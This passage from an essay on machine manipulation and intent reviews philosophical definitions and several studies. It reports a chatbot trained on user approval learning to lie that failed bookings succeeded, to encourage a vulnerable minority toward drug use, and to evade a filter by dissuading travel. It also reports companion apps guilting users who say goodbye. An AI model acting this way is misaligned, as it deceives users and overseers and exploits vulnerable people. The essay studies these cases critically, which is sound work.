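Jessica Pepp and colleagues, the philosophers who gave the Instagram example, say that the algorithm manipulates people and that manipulation doesn't require an intention. On their view, the algorithm manipulates people if its behaviour tends to bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why it behaves that way.

Others could insist that manipulation requires an intention and conclude that the algorithm manipulates nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many people will probably find both answers unappealing. The second has one advantage, since "manipulative" usually sounds like an accusation and the algorithm is not a person we can accuse. But a user who spends three hours watching videos she despises is harmed in much the same way whether or not an engineer planned it.

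One compromise is that manipulation in the full sense requires an intention, but technology can manipulate people in a looser sense. In Sven Nyholm's version, technologies can treat people in "manipulation-like ways", and humans and technologies can manipulate people as a team. The team idea fits a sales department that asks a chatbot for the most effective pitch and sends out whatever it writes. It fits the Instagram engineer much less well, because he would be horrified to learn what his algorithm was doing. Also, if a company's rules forbid manipulation, its staff can't tell whether the rules apply to something described as "manipulation-like".

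A fourth answer is that the software manipulates people if it influences them without any concern for whether it shows them good reasons, which is how Michael Klenk understands manipulation in general. On a variant of this view, it is the designer who must lack that concern. Suppose that two companies release identical feeds, one after months of testing for harmful effects and the other after none. On this variant, only the second feed is manipulative, although users of both see the same videos. The designer's carelessness is therefore a poor test of whether users have been manipulated, even though it is a good reason to blame the second company.

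Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that the choice of definition also affects what engineers build. In his example, a digital health assistant reviews a user's purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". If manipulation is hidden influence, the company might only have to explain where the message came from and what it was for. If manipulation is indifference to reasons, the company has to find out whether the assistant uses shame because it helps people see a good reason to eat differently or just because it changes what they order. The second requirement protects users better, because a person can know how an app is shaming him and still feel ashamed.

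The first and fourth answers seem the most useful, and they agree about the Instagram algorithm. They also fit our description of Mia's whimpering at bedtime, which her father can call manipulative without blaming her.

### What would count as evidence of a machine's intention?

Some researchers think that a machine can have something close enough to an intention for us to test. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. But the system may never discover this, or it may do the rewarded thing once by chance while trying out different actions. To identify systems that reliably act on their incentives, they therefore say that a system intends to do something if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective.

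Evidence that the Instagram algorithm had such an intention would include training records showing that extreme videos raised its reward, and a consistent pattern of recommending them. The pattern alone could just be the machine's equivalent of a habit. The evidence would be stronger if users started skipping those videos and the algorithm found another way to keep them watching.

Hal Ashton starts from criminal law to define intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, his most basic definition has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and it benefits from the result. The Instagram algorithm plausibly meets all four for viewing time, which it measures, predicts and gets rewarded for. It doesn't measure fear, so under this definition it doesn't intend to frighten anyone, even if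 fear keeps people watching. To apply the definition, an investigator would need to know what the software measures and predicts.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) also argues for a definition of intent that covers side effects, as the law does. If an algorithm predicted that a video would distress someone and showed it anyway, it might obliquely intend the distress. This definition could give companies a bad incentive to avoid collecting information about distress, since an algorithm without that information can't predict distress and so wouldn't count as intending it. We would then have to ask why the company didn't collect the information.

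### Guarantee the result and see what changes

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea that a person intends an effect if she would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system can show comedy, drama or addictive videos. Half of the users like comedy and half like drama, but all of them will watch the addictive videos. The system scores 1 when someone watches and 0 when they don't.

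Addictive videos therefore score 1 on average, while showing everyone comedy would score 0.5. If people watched no matter what the system showed them, comedy would score 1 too, and addictive videos would have no advantage. So the system shows addictive videos in order to get people to watch. But the same calculation applies to a system that learns each person's taste and shows comedy only to people who like it. Both systems aim to get people to watch, so the definition identifies an aim but can't be used to determine which system is manipulative.

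We can tell the two systems apart by changing the users. Ward and colleagues also describe a user who isn't tempted by addictive videos and watches only what matches her taste. The system that already follows people's tastes can carry on as before. The other now scores 0 unless it changes. If it does change, that suggests it was using addictive videos only because they worked. If it can't change and keeps offering her videos she never watches, its behaviour is more like a habit than a plan.

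We often can't see what a system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. If the system behaves differently once an outcome is guaranteed, that outcome was probably one of its aims. They apply this test to software that plays the video game CoinRun. Its trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still headed for the far end, so collecting the coin was not its aim. In the terms we used for habits, the function of running to the right was to get the coin, because that earned the reward. So we can't work out what software is trying to do just from what its engineers reward.

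The same test applies to chatbots. A user told GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. It told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic to it. One aim of the first reply therefore seems to have been to get him to seek help.

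Another example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying he already knew how to make it, the model refused to translate them. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him how to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive made the model treat the request as dangerous. Ward and colleagues mention this possibility, and add that the new wording may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. Their examples are single conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

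### Training a chatbot on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to please its users. They started with a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

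In one set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking system returned an error that the users couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, it learned to agree even with extreme opinions. In conversations that resembled therapy, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

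Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers also ran the experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% responded well to harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest suitable advice. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the results were similar when the descriptions gave other clues.

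The experiment shows that the chatbot's harmful replies had a function, because training made them more common when they earned good ratings. It is less clear that the chatbot was aiming at good ratings, as saying that it "preyed on" vulnerable people would imply. It might have learned only to encourage people who fit a certain description. Ward's test could help researchers find out. They would tell the chatbot that a vulnerable user will give it a good rating whatever it says, and see whether it still encourages him to take drugs.

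Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes while describing how to manipulate him for his own benefit. This reasoning may not be evidence of an intention, sincere or otherwise, because what a language model writes down may not be what produces its answer. The researchers had not trained the chatbot on written reasoning, and they suspected it was repeating the kind of excuse it had learned to give users. People also invent flattering explanations for their habits, so we shouldn't put much more trust in habitual Dana's account of herself.

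The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding conversations that model safe behaviour to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and abusive language, but did little to stop its harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when the added conversations made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

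These results show that a small minority of users can be enough to teach a chatbot to manipulate them, and that a company could miss this if it looked only at average behaviour. All the users were simulated, so how often such behaviour occurs in real products remains unknown from these results.

### When the user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides evidence about real companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. Most of the companies behind these apps earn more if people use them for longer. In data from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, which gives an app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

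The researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, the model said goodbye. Two people checked whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

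De Freitas and colleagues think this contrast reflects what each app is designed for. That is plausible, but the apps also differ in other ways. Several offer a huge choice of characters, some written by users, and a boyfriend character's replies may be possessive because someone wrote him that way. Other replies could be imitations of romantic fiction. To show that a company had selected these replies because they keep people talking, we would need to know what it rewarded during training and which versions it tested.

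In a further experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and they could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and reply and rated how liable the company should be. The neutral reply differed slightly between the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent | Company's liability, out of 100 |
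|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 58 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 64 |
| It grabs the user's arm and says he isn't going | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 76 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 61 |
| It asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 66 |
| It says that it exists only for the user and needs him | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 76 |

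All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, but there was no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. The hint about one more thing worked mainly through curiosity, while some of the others made people angry enough to argue. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it even after the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

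The most effective reply was the hint about one more thing. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but did not reliably hold the company more liable for it. They judged the company much more harshly when the chatbot was needy or controlling. They may have been reacting more to how unpleasant a reply was than to how well it worked. That makes sense if they were thinking about distress, but their judgments would be a poor guide to how much of users' time each tactic takes.

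### Before and after the company knows

A chatbot can't pay compensation, and resenting it would achieve little. Gervais and Nay note that AI systems are not legal persons, and describe legal intent as a tool for assigning blame and managing risk. On their view, a court could treat a system's behaviour as intentional without deciding that it had a mind. But somebody else would still have to bear the consequences. Carroll and colleagues state that talking about a system's intent does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe.

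How much blame a company deserves before it learns of a harmful pattern depends on what it could have foreseen. The first company to find that its software had learned to frighten people might be in unlucky Dana's position. A company that trains a chatbot on user ratings today has less of an excuse. It may not be able to predict that its chatbot will criticise the weather in New York, but it can easily find out that this kind of training can produce deception. If it knows about the risk and releases the chatbot without checking, it is probably reckless, and if it has never looked into the risk, it is negligent.

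In Hart and Honoré's terms, users who taught the chatbot to behave this way don't relieve the company of responsibility, because their choice was not an informed one. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a comforting lie doesn't know that it is a lie or how the company will use the rating. Williams and colleagues mention another kind of user, who deliberately rewards harmful replies to corrupt the system. That user deserves much of the blame, though the company may still be at fault for making this easy.

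Suppose the company behind a companion app now reads the audit and learns that its chatbot makes people feel guilty for leaving. If the company keeps these replies because they increase use, guilt has become its means of making money, even though nobody there came up with the idea. If its managers dislike the replies but decide that removing them would cost too much, they are knowingly harming users. In both cases the company can no longer say it didn't know, although the software and its users' experience haven't changed.

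A company that tries to fix the problem deserves credit, but it also has to check what its chatbot does instead. The chatbot that stopped lying about bookings would have passed a test for lies, so the company should look for other ways people end up without the tickets they wanted, and compare what the chatbot tells different kinds of users.

A company may also owe something to the people its software has already affected, but it can't easily help them if it doesn't know what the software said to them. According to Carroll and colleagues, the legal scholar Lauren Willis warns that companies which personalise their marketing may produce too many versions to monitor or recover later. That is a reason to keep better records before releasing the software. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts treat it as important evidence, and a company's records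 of what it tested and why may contain it.

Outsiders can rarely carry out these checks, because most large platforms keep their systems secret. A company also cannot rely on its users to report problems. If they react as people did in the liability experiment, they will complain about a chatbot that begs them to stay but hardly ever about one that always has something more to say.
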